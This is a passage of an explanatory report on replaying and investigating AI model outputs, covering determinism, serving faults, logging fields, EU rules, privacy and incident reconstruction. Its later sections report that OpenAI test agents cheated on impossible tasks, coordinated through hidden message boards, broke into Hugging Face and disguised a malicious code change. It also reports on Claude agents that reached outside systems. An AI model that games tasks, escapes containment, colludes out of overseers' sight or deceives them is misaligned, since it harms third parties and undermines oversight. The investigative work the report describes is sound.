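The simplest method is to process every request separately, but that wastes most of the chip's capacity. The usual alternative is batch-invariant kernels, which are slower because they can't switch to the fastest method for each batch size. In Thinking Machines Lab's test with Qwen3-8B, 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first version of the new kernels and 42 seconds after some improvements. LMSYS reported that SGLang's deterministic mode took 34% longer on average, and recommended it mainly for debugging and reproducing results. Gond and colleagues found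 that this mode processed 24–36% fewer tokens per second on various workloads, while *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a drop of up to 52% for Llama 3 models. These figures don't all measure the same thing. For instance, taking 34% longer means processing about 25% fewer tokens per second.

The slowdown is particularly large when only one customer needs an exact replay. Gond and colleagues measured a server that produced 845 tokens per second for ten ordinary requests and 931 for eleven. When they made the eleventh request deterministic, SGLang had to use slower kernels for the whole batch, including the ten requests that gained nothing from them, and the total fell to about 415 tokens per second.

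Their own system, LLM-42, produced 911 tokens per second in the same situation. It lets the server make rounding errors and then corrects the ones that matter, a method that they call decode-verify-rollback:

1. The server processes the prompt in a fixed way, without mixing it arbitrarily with other prompts. This gives a reliable first token.
2. It generates the next few dozen tokens at full speed, in ordinary batches, but doesn't show them to the user yet.
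3. It runs those tokens through the same model again in a pass of fixed size. Because the size never changes, the kernels always add in the same order.
4. It compares the two sets of tokens. If they all match, it releases them. If one doesn't, it keeps the tokens before it, replaces it with the token from the second pass and discards the rest.
5. It also replaces the cached results with those from the second pass, since even matching tokens can leave slightly different numbers in the cache. Then it continues from there.

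The second pass is fairly quick because the chip can process all the tokens together instead of one after another. More than half of the requests in one test never needed a correction. Larger windows create more extra work because one mismatch makes the server discard everything after it. The server had to generate about 7% extra tokens with 32 tokens in each window, and 46% extra with 256. Even when every request had to be deterministic, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's deterministic mode on all but one of the workloads.

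Customers ask for determinism one request at a time, which suits planned tests and audits. It's less useful for investigating accidents, because nobody knew beforehand that the insurer's customer would get a wrong answer. If the original answer came from an ordinary batch, rerunning the request deterministically will give the same answer each time, but that might not be the answer the insurer's customer saw. A company that wants to be able to replay any output exactly has to pay extra for determinism on every request.

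### How deterministic the deterministic modes are

Qin and colleagues call a system deterministic if two requests with the same prompt and the same random-number state always have identical scores, down to the last bit, and identical tokens at every position that both reach. The definition applies when the weights, numerical formats and all the relevant hardware and software are the same. The results must not depend on what else the server is doing or what is in its cache. This is stricter than requiring the same text, since two runs can choose the same words with slightly different scores.

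They then tested SGLang and vLLM, another widely used serving program, by comparing scores in four situations. The table shows how many pairs matched exactly. "Written vs re-read" compares the model's scores when it generated an answer with its scores when it read the same answer back as part of a prompt.

| Software and mode | Model | Different batches (of 296) | Prompt in pieces (of 90) | Written vs re-read (of 384) | Reused cache (of 14) |
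|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, normal | Llama 3.1 8B | 177 | 49 | 53 | 3 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (FA3) | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic (Triton) | Llama 3.1 8B | 296 | 90 | 3 | 13 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant (FA3) | Gemma 3 4B | 193 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| SGLang, deterministic (FA3) | Gemma 3 4B | 206 | 70 | 5 | 10 |
| Vosti | Gemma 3 4B | 296 | 90 | 384 | 14 |

FA3 and Triton are different sets of kernels for one of the model's main operations. The deterministic modes worked well in some combinations and badly in others, so a setting called "deterministic" doesn't guarantee an exact replay. A mismatch in the table may be far too small to change any text, and Qin and colleagues don't claim every mismatch is a bug.

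The "written vs re-read" column matters to anyone who wants to know how likely the model was to write "30". The easy way to find out is to feed the recorded answer back into the model and read off the scores. In most of these set-ups, those scores would differ slightly from the ones the model computed when it wrote the answer. The difference wouldn't change the conclusion if "30" was far ahead, but it might if "30" and the other number were nearly tied.

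Vosti, the researchers' own system, matched on all 5,488 comparisons across seven models. The researchers also wrote a machine-checked proof that scheduling and caching can't affect its scores, provided the compiler and the chip work correctly. Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant modes but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic ones. Its guarantee applies only to a fixed set-up, so a different chip or compiler version could give different scores. It also doesn't guarantee that the scores are right, because a deterministic system can repeat the same wrong score every time.

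Changing one kernel can be enough to prevent an exact replay. In *Deterministic LLM Inference Across GPU Kernels*, Chen (2026) compared two interchangeable kernels for 8-bit models, using the same hardware, weights and prompts. Each kernel always reproduced its own results, but the two never generated the same text as each other. The 8-bit sums were exact, because whole numbers don't need rounding. The differences came from the last step, where the kernels multiply by scale factors and round the result. When Chen made the scale factors powers of two, multiplying by them no longer caused rounding, and the two kernels produced the same text on all eight prompts at three model sizes. The change had little effect on the models' accuracy at predicting text.

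Using more digits also helps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan et al., 2025) proposes storing weights as 16-bit numbers but doing all the arithmetic in 32 bits. The order of addition can still vary, but the rounding errors are much smaller, so they change the outcome of fewer near-ties.

### Three faults at Anthropic

The variation described so far occurs when servers work as designed. The faults that made Claude's answers uneven in August and September 2025 could look similar from outside. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip (Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs), and the three faults described in its postmortem overlapped in time.

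The first was the routing error, which sent some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to long-context servers. A load-balancing change on 29 August raised the share of misrouted requests from 0.8% to a peak of 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of misrouted requests never exceeded 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock and was below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

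The second fault began on 25 August with a misconfiguration on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own API. It sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, which put Thai and Chinese characters into English answers and obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. Anthropic didn't publish the share of requests affected.

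The compiler bug started with a difference in precision. Claude computed its token probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits for speed. Two parts of the program could then identify different tokens as the most probable, and the most probable token sometimes dropped out altogether. Anthropic noticed this in December 2024 and added a workaround for requests at a temperature of zero. In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both the 25th and the 26th), it released new sampling code that fixed the mismatch, and it removed the workaround.

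The workaround had also been hiding a different bug. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and at certain batch sizes this method returned completely wrong results. The symptoms changed when engineers turned on their debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and found complaints about Opus 3 that were consistent with it. It couldn't reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It didn't report what share of requests this bug affected, either.

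For about a week, a bad answer from Sonnet 4 could have come from the routing error, the TPU misconfiguration or possibly the compiler bug. An investigator couldn't identify the cause from the model name and date alone. Knowing the type of server and chip would narrow down the causes a lot, since misrouting affected only requests on the long-context servers, and the other two faults occurred only on TPUs. Knowing the batch size would help to distinguish the misconfiguration from the compiler bug.

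An average over all requests could easily hide such a fault. Suppose Sonnet 4 normally succeeded on 90% of requests for some task, but on only 70% of misrouted ones. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate would be 89.84%, a drop nobody would notice. Even at the peak of 16%, it would only fall to 86.8%. Grouping the results by server type would show the full 20-point gap.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the company didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Routing and hardware data would be useful then, because a log can record which server handled a request without including what the customer wrote.

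Without this data, re-running the request could have been misleading. An engineer who took a complaint about a misrouted request and sent the same prompt to a normal server would probably have got a good answer. She might then have attributed the original bad answer to random sampling.

### What a matching replay leaves open

Suppose the insurer's provider replays the request and gets "30 days" again, with scores that match the originals to the last bit. This is strong evidence that the provider has correctly identified the weights, context, settings and serving software, because a mistake in any of them would probably have changed some of the scores. If only the text matches, the evidence is weaker, since a slightly different model could easily write the same twenty tokens. A mismatch would show that something was different in the replay, but would not identify the difference.

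The replay also shows the provider how close the decision was, even if nobody saved the scores at the time. If "30" had a probability of 0.51 and "60" had 0.48, the random draw or a rounding error could have decided the answer. If "30" had 0.97, the provider can largely rule out those two explanations.

The provider still doesn't know where the 0.97 came from, because the outdated leaflet, the system prompt and the weights were the same in the original run and the replay. Repeating the replay would give the same answer each time. To find out whether the leaflet mattered, the provider would have to remove it and run the model again, which would no longer be an exact replay.

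## What should be recorded with an output

The insurer's provider could attempt that replay only if somebody had saved the context, settings and server details when the assistant wrote "30 days". Most of this is hard to recover later, so companies have to choose what to save before anything goes wrong, without knowing which outputs anyone will ask about.

### The fields

No single party has all the facts. In this table, the user is the insurer's customer, the deployer is the insurer, and the provider is the company that runs the model. The provider should return some fields with the reply, and the deployer should save them next to it. The other fields can stay with whoever holds them until an investigator asks for them.

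| Field | Investigator's question | Who holds it | With the output, or on request? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output and session identifiers | Which logged output is this complaint about? | Provider and deployer; the user, if the screen shows them | With the output |
| Time of every action | What happened first, and which versions were live? | Each party, for its own actions | Time of the output travels; the rest on request |
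| Model version | Which weights ran, and in what numerical format? | Deployer has the snapshot name; provider has the weights | Snapshot name travels; hash of the weights on request |
| Configuration versions | Which system prompt, tools, filters and routing rules were in use? | Deployer and provider, for their own layers | Version numbers travel; contents on request |
| Exact context | What text did the model have before it? | Deployer has its own part; only the provider has all of it | On request |
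| Tool calls and results | What did the system do, and what came back? | Whoever runs the tool, usually the deployer | On request |
| Memory changes and delegation | Where did a stored note or an instruction come from? | Usually the deployer | On request |
| Filter decisions | Did a filter block or cut the reply, or cause a switch of model? | Whoever runs the filter | Outcome travels; details on request |
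| Sampling settings and seed | How much could chance have mattered? | Deployer has the settings it chose; provider has the rest | On request |
| Probabilities of the leading tokens | How close was the decision? | Provider | On request |
| Hardware, server type, serving build and batch size | Did a fault affect only some servers? | Provider | On request |
| Human approvals | Who allowed the action, and what did they see? | Deployer | On request |
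| Tamper-evident hash | Has anyone changed the record since? | Deployer and provider, ideally with a copy elsewhere | With the output |

The fields attached to an output can be small, because their purpose is to help find the rest of the record. If the chat window shows a reference number, the insurer can use it to look up the exact request. Without that number, a customer may have only a screenshot, and the insurer has to search its logs by time and wording. Ezell and colleagues describe how users reporting a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company can then use to find the logs.

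Recorded times can give the wrong order of events, because the parts of a system may run on different machines whose clocks disagree. Suppose the insurer's records show that an employee replaced the outdated leaflet at 14:03:05 and that the search ran at 14:03:07. If the two clocks differ by three seconds, the search may have run first and fetched the old leaflet. Saving the version of the leaflet with the search result would show which one the search fetched, without relying on either clock.

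### Two proposals for recording agents

An agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps, usually with tools, so its final message may reveal little about what went wrong. Ezell and colleagues proposed in August 2025 that companies keep activity logs, system documentation and tool information.

Their activity logs would cover the inputs and outputs of every component, including scaffolding, filters and any second model that checks the first one's answers. A log of the model alone would show the insurer that the outdated leaflet was in the context. A log of the search would also show whether the current leaflet was among the results and where it ranked.

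System documentation includes a change log for each model version, covering its training data, feedback and learning methods, and the code around it. Tool information includes the state of a tool before, during and after the agent used it. If a shopping agent buys two kettles instead of one, a record of its actions might show that it added one kettle to the basket, and only the basket's earlier state would show that one was already there.

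Ezell and colleagues propose that companies include only some of this information in an incident report, namely the exact model and system version, the temperature and seed where these aren't sensitive, basic facts about the tools, and a redacted log. Companies would keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. After a serious incident, investigators might also get access to the model itself, in the same version and runtime environment as in the incident.

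*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) collects the views of 23 experts on what to report when an attacker compromises an agent. It calls for a record of the agent's whole trajectory, meaning the sequence of messages, reasoning, tool calls and memory accesses that led to the incident. An attacker may have tampered with the agent's memory long before the harmful action, and the manipulated context may no longer exist afterwards. The paper therefore proposes saving the full context in a tamper-resistant form as the agent runs. If the agent can change a data source, a version number may not be enough, and the company should save the data itself.

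Their list also separates what the design allowed from what the agent did. An agent may have access to twelve tools but use two, or have permission to act alone but stop for approval before one step. In one of their examples, an agent writes code that exposes private data, and a human then approves and deploys the code. The approval is important, but an investigator would also want to know whether the human saw the code or a one-line summary of it.

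Pustozerova and colleagues explain that their security focus is the reason for three additions to the earlier proposal:

- **Memory:** every read and write, so that investigators can find tampering.
- **Delegation and trust boundaries:** who started the task, who passed it on, and whose permissions the agent used for each tool call. An agent acting as the customer and one acting under its own account may have access to different files.
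- **Communication between agents:** which agents took part and what messages they exchanged, because a fault can come from the way several agents interact even when each works as intended.

Pustozerova and colleagues' table has no row for the model version, temperature or seed, probably because they mean it to extend existing reporting schemes. Neither proposal's table has a row for the type of server or chip, which would have distinguished Anthropic's overlapping faults in 2025. Someone investigating an agent would do best with a record of everything in both tables, plus the server and chip type.

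The newer list includes authentication tokens, which are digital keys that prove an account's identity and are unrelated to tokens of text. They need care because a log full of working keys would be valuable to a thief. Saving an identifier for each key, rather than the key itself, would usually be enough to show which permissions the agent used.

### What logging software saves by default

Most companies won't design a log from scratch. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, gives monitoring software a common set of field names. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers calls to AI models. A span is a record of one operation, such as a single request to a model.

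The specification requires only the operation type and the provider name in every such record. It also requires the requested model, the conversation ID and the seed if they are available or the request uses them. It recommends recording the response ID, the temperature, the model that generated the response, and the number of input tokens that came from the provider's cache. Recording the requested model and the responding model in separate fields is useful because a difference between them can reveal a fallback.

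Developers have to opt in to recording the text of messages, system instructions and tool definitions, and the specification warns that messages are likely to contain personal data. With only the default fields, the insurer might learn that the assistant received 6,000 input tokens but not what they contained.

Even the optional fields may not be enough. The field for retrieved documents should contain each document's identifier and relevance score, but needn't include its text. If the insurer corrected the leaflet and kept the same identifier, an investigator who followed the record would find the new leaflet, with the 60-day limit. To avoid this, the insurer would need to keep old versions of its documents or save the retrieved text with each request.

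These conventions may still change. OpenTelemetry gives them the status "Development". Wang (2026), writing for the software company TrueFoundry, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June. That repository had no official release as of 21 August. A company that adopts the conventions should therefore record which version it used, because a later change to a field's name could make old logs harder to read.

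### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires logs for systems it classes as high-risk, including some used in recruitment and in pricing life and health insurance. Under Article 12, these systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after its release, and monitor its operation.

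Article 19 of the EU AI Act requires providers to keep the logs they control, and Article 26(6) requires the same of deployers. Both must keep them for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise. In the Act, the "provider" is the company that develops the AI system or puts its name on it, which may not be the company that runs the underlying model.

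The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that for other systems, the Act names no fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. They add that keeping logs for six months may not be enough if an attacker compromises an agent gradually and nobody notices until later.

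None of these duties applies yet. The 2026 Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I, such as machinery. An assistant that only answers questions about claim deadlines would probably not be high-risk, so the insurer might never have to keep these logs.

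Standards bodies are working on the missing detail. The draft of ISO/IEC 24970, *Artificial intelligence* (2025), says a log entry can contain a time, source, event type, severity level and the data itself. Developers would choose which events to log according to risk and explain their choice in the documentation. They would also have to explain how accurate their timestamps are and what the system does if the log runs out of memory.

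The draft's possible triggers for a log entry include software errors, unusual inputs, suspected attacks, human interventions, and ordinary user requests and their outcomes. Ordinary requests matter most in the insurer's case because "You have 30 days" is a fluent answer to a normal question, and a system that logged only errors and suspected attacks would have no record of it. According to the draft, developers can't know everything they need to log until a system is in use.

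In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* had reached its final draft. ISO's catalogue lists it as under publication, in production steps that take up to seven weeks. A related European standard, EN 18229-1, is further behind. Its May draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment. Smith explains that a company following the European standard would benefit from a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. According to VDE's *A look into draft standards for AI system logging*, the European standard covers the choice of events to log, monitoring by deployers and the contents of the instructions for use.

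### Detecting changes to a record

After a complaint, either company might have a reason to alter its log. A hash chain makes this easier to detect. The software computes a hash for each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

$$h_n = H(r_n, h_{n-1})$$

Here $r_n$ is entry number $n$, $h_{n-1}$ is the previous hash, and $H$ is the hash function. If someone edits entry 50, its hash and every later hash change. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company needs to send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. The hashes of an edited log will then no longer match the outside copies.

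The hash sent with an output does the same job on a smaller scale. The provider hashes its full record of the request and returns the hash with the reply. If the provider later hands over the record, the insurer can check that it is the one the provider had at the time, even though the insurer had not seen it before.

A plain hash can reveal a short text, because anyone with the hash could also hash likely answers, such as "30 days" and "60 days", and see which one matches. To prevent this, the software can add a long random value to the record before hashing it and keep that value secret until an investigator needs it.

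A matching hash shows that nobody has changed an entry since an outside party received the hash, but the entry may have been wrong from the start. This limit also applies to a framework of this kind promoted by VeritasChain Standards Organization, which uses digital signatures and outside copies. The organization says that the framework offers "mathematical proof" instead of logs that people must trust. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate its own logs. Software outside the agent's control should write them, though it can record only the events that reach it.

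### Labels on AI-made content

These records are different from labels that mark content as AI-made, though people sometimes confuse the two. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a technical standard for such labels. Software can attach signed information to a file, such as a picture or video, about which program created it and how somebody edited it. The signature helps reveal whether anyone has changed the file since.

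A label may identify the tool that made a picture, but it doesn't normally include the system prompt, the retrieved documents or the state of the server. It can also disappear, for example when somebody takes a screenshot, so the lack of a label doesn't show that a person made the picture. The insurer's customer already knew she was talking to an AI system, and a label on its reply wouldn't have helped her find out about the leaflet.

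### Privacy

The strongest reason to keep less is that the most useful fields are often the most personal. Somebody asking an insurer about a claim may mention an illness, a divorce or a bank account. If the insurer keeps every conversation in full, a leak would expose thousands of customers who never had a complaint.

Redaction works well for copies that a company shares, but redacting the only copy can remove the text that caused the output. Suppose the customer mentioned that she bought her policy in 2019, and the year led the assistant to use the older limit. If the software blanked out the year, an investigator would never see the connection. The redacted text would also contain different tokens, so nobody could use it for an exact replay.

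The insurer could instead delete the text and keep only a hash. If the customer had saved her own transcript, the hash could confirm it was genuine. But a hash can't recover text that nobody saved, and the customer's transcript wouldn't include the leaflet or the system prompt, since she never saw them.

Tiered retention is a better compromise. The insurer could keep versions, filter outcomes and server details for a long time, because these records reveal little about the customer. It would delete the full text sooner, unless somebody complained. Ezell and colleagues recommend a default retention period of this kind, extended for investigations and for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions or make purchases.

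The first period may be too short. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept organisations' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. The insurer's customer might not discover the mistake until the insurer rejected her claim two months later, and a provider with a 30-day limit would have deleted its copy by then. Some OpenAI and Anthropic customers have agreements under which the provider stores nothing by default, so these deployers have to keep their own records.

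A company can combine deletion with a hash chain by encrypting each conversation with a separate key and hashing the encrypted version. Destroying a key makes that conversation unreadable but leaves the chain intact. VeritasChain proposes this method for complying with European privacy law.

Documentation about the system itself usually contains much less personal data, so companies can keep it longer. NTIA's *AI System Documentation* (2024), a policy report from a US government agency, supports keeping it while a system is in development or use and for some years afterwards. The proposals it cites include one for three years and another for at least seven.

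### Cost, secrecy and court orders

Text takes little space to store. If the insurer's assistant answers 10,000 questions a day, each with a context of 10,000 tokens, it produces 400 megabytes of records a day at roughly four bytes per token. Six months of records would take up about 73 gigabytes, which would fit on a phone.

Saving the whole context at every turn of a chat can make the log much larger, because the software typically sends the earlier turns again each time. If each of twenty turns adds 500 tokens, the conversation contains 10,000 tokens, but the log would store 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 105,000. The insurer can avoid this duplication by saving each piece of text once and listing which pieces went into each context.

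Token probabilities take up far more space than text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, a full set needs 100 kilobytes for every token the model writes, or 100 megabytes for a 1,000-token answer. Saving only the ten most likely tokens and their probabilities takes about 60 bytes per token, and would probably still show whether "60" was a close second to "30". Storage cost is therefore a good reason to leave out most of the model's internal numbers, but not to leave out the context. ISO/IEC also notes that logging can slow a system down, which may matter more to a busy provider than the price of storage.

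Trade secrecy is a stronger objection to publishing records than to keeping them. A provider that doesn't want competitors to see its system prompts, filters or routing rules can hash each version, return the hash with the output, and show the contents only to an investigator. Ezell and colleagues suggest giving investigators supervised access on the company's premises or a special interface to the model. Without regulation, though, they expect investigators to depend on companies' voluntary cooperation.

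Forced disclosure also carries risks. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that someone could attack a system in order to trigger an incident report that reveals confidential information. They recommend deciding separately what a company should log and what it should disclose, so that it can keep detailed evidence without reporting all of it.

Courts can demand logs that a company kept for other purposes. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times and others, a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted. That November, she ordered the company to hand over 20 million de-identified conversations, written mostly by people who had nothing to do with the dispute.

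A short retention period limits how many old conversations a court can demand, but it can't guarantee privacy, because a court can order a company to stop deleting. Destroying encryption keys has the same limit, since a preservation order would normally cover the keys too. De-identification gives users some protection after an order, although details in a conversation may still reveal who they are. For the insurer, this is another reason to keep full conversations only as long as customers are likely to need them for a complaint.

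## Reconstructing events from incomplete records

Companies rarely keep every field that an investigator would like, and some of what they do keep goes missing, so a reconstruction usually has to work from whatever survives. In the insurer's case, it might go as follows:

1. Collect the records. The insurer has the customer's screenshot, the chat log, the search log and the edit history of its document store.
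2. Join them. The chat log and the search log share a session identifier. The edit history doesn't, so the insurer has to match it to the others by time or by the wording of the leaflet.
3. Put the events in order. Timestamps help, and so does logic, since the assistant can't have used a leaflet before the search fetched it.
4. Mark the gaps. If a server restarted and the chat log is empty from 19:02 to 19:05, the timeline should show three unknown minutes.
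5. Test rival timelines. The customer may have asked her question before an employee replaced the leaflet, or she may have asked afterwards and the search may have used an old copy. In the second case, other customers who asked that evening would probably have had the old leaflet too.
6. Give each statement its own level of confidence. The insurer may be almost certain that the search returned the old leaflet, but much less sure when the employee replaced it.

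This is manageable for one short chat. In the summer of 2026, investigators had to do it for about 1,200 AI agents.

### How two companies found the same incident

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had got into its systems. The intruder turned out to be a large group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing. Each agent had a task from ExploitGym, a test of how well AI systems can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from one another. Many of the tasks were impossible. Agents that couldn't solve theirs looked for ways to cheat, found they could leave messages for each other in an internal store of software packages, and eventually broke into Hugging Face.

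OpenAI didn't know at first that its agents were responsible. According to its technical report, the company made the connection on 20 July, while investigating an alert about its own research systems. Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored in an account on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in. It also reported that its own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside account.

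The credentials alone would have been weaker evidence, because agents had found some credentials on the public internet, where a different intruder could have found them too. The address and the account are much harder to explain as a coincidence.

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Bruce Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's account of how it reconstructed the attack. The company recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs on a server they had used, and matched them with its own platform's logs. Much of the material was encrypted, but the company deciphered most of it using open-weight AI models. The logs showed in detail what the agents did, but OpenAI held the records of their reasoning.

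### Choosing the transcripts

The main account of the agents' side is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave the investigators free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

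OpenAI supplied a copy of the agents' main message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most of these were fragments, because agents had split each file they shared into hundreds or thousands of entries. After reassembling the fragments, the investigators counted over 70,000 separate messages and files.

They also needed transcripts, which contain each agent's reasoning and actions. By the second visit they had about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. To estimate how much was missing, they randomly sampled messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the agent that wrote each one. They found the author of only three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI did the same with about 300 such messages, traced a quarter of them, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The set could also be unrepresentative, because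 the search was less likely to pick up agents that spent their time on other things.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the message board. This brought the total to about 1,300. The investigators then had an AI system look for the exact action that produced each of 100 randomly chosen messages, and it found 93. Wijk and colleagues conclude that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. With a sample of 100, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The test is also weak evidence about communication elsewhere. Some agents exchanged files through outside services, for example, though the investigators think this was a small minority of the relevant communication.

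Anthropic missed an incident when it first searched for those involving its own models. On 30 July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. A misconfiguration had left the tests connected to the internet. Anthropic had used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access. In August, while preparing transcripts for METR, it found another set with internet access that the search had missed, and this set contained a fourth incident, from January.

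The company then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to cybersecurity. Software first flagged 9.2 million transcripts that showed signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is reassuring, but it is a fairly weak test of the search. A search with a 70% chance of catching each such incident would still catch all four about a quarter of the time (0.7<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.24). Claude also never reviewed the roughly 98% of transcripts that the first stage removed, so the search would have missed any incident without the expected signs of internet access.

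### Working out the times

Wijk and colleagues established that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators' timeline, in UTC, is as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 July, about 21:00 | The first runs in the transcripts begin |
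| 8 July, by 17:00 | Some agents are exchanging messages through another part of the package store |
| 8 July, about 23:00 | One agent starts the main message board |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | An agent finds working Hugging Face credentials |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | An agent gets data out of a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, about 16:00 | An agent runs its own commands on Hugging Face's servers |
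| 12 July, about 01:30 | A large share of the agents stop at the same time |
| 13 July | Hugging Face locks out the remaining agents |

Hugging Face's own timeline starts at 02:28 on 9 July, before the agents had found any of the credentials in the table. It probably starts then because it includes the agents' earlier steps through other organisations' systems.

The times of individual actions are estimates. OpenAI's transcripts gave only an approximate start and end time for each run, and the company said it couldn't recover the rest with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore looked for steps where the agent received the time, for instance in a reply from a website, and estimated the times of the steps in between. If the time was 10:00 at step 200 and 10:20 at step 240, they would put step 210 at 10:05. This assumes that every step takes equally long, so the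 estimate would be wrong if the agent had spent fifteen minutes waiting at step 205.

To check the method, the investigators hid one known time and estimated it from others nearby, repeating this about 139,000 times. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the largest error was about nine hours. These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, because the known times were clustered and the test worked only where others were close by. In a smaller but more independent check, OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 actions. The investigators' times were accurate to within seconds for the ten actions where an agent had seen the time, and to within a few minutes for the ten whose times were estimated.

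The investigators still expect errors of several hours in some places, especially near the beginning or end of a transcript. The events in the table are far enough apart that their order is unlikely to be wrong. But if two agents had the same idea a minute apart, the estimated times couldn't show which had it first. Messages are more useful for working out the order, because an agent can reply to a message only after another agent has posted it.

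### Gaps and misreadings

Most of the transcripts are missing small pieces, partly because the agents' computing environments sometimes reset. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased the latest part of its transcript, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages from itself and wrote in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them. Other transcripts end too early, and in one case a message appeared on the board two hours after its apparent author's transcript stopped.

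Complete records can also be hard to understand. The agents wrote to each other in dense abbreviations and often used the term "PHASEONE". Wijk and colleagues first thought that it referred to a phase in one of the agents' large joint projects. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name. One agent with this name had started the board, and a second had taken over its work and coordinated hundreds of others. The term usually referred to the second agent, which sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The first interpretation could easily have led the researchers to mistake one influential agent's orders for stages in a shared plan.

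The investigators never established why so many agents, including the most important coordinators of the attack, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The agents may have used up the budgets that OpenAI had set for their runs, but two batches that had started at different times stopped together, and the investigators didn't see agents discussing a shared deadline. The investigators think that some outside process probably ended the runs. Activity on the board also fell, which suggests that most of the agents had really stopped, rather than continued without being recorded.

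The investigators didn't examine the ends of these transcripts, which might have shown whether the agents broke off in the middle of an action. A log from the software that started and stopped the runs would probably settle the question. The answer matters because the attack had largely died down before Hugging Face locked the remaining agents out. If something at OpenAI accidentally ended most of the runs, the attack might have gone much further without that accident.

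### Who read the transcripts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators couldn't read them all. They gave most of the work to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators got the figure of 700 attackers by having the model check every transcript for signs that the agent in it had taken part.

One AI analyst missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as harmless, and the analyst's summary didn't make the deception clear.

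GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, so it might mislead the investigators on purpose. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have. They thought a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors, but people couldn't have read this much in six days.

The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. They also couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This ruled out experiments like those Anthropic later did, in which it re-ran its models from points in the transcripts with some of the evidence changed.

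The agreement with OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and the period from 26 June to 13 July. The investigation did not cover how training led to the behaviour or whether the incident was part of a wider pattern. Agents had been using improvised message boards during training since May, so a timeline that starts in late June can't show how the practice began. It also can't cover the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they note otherwise, nothing removed was important to their conclusions.

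### Records that the agents could change

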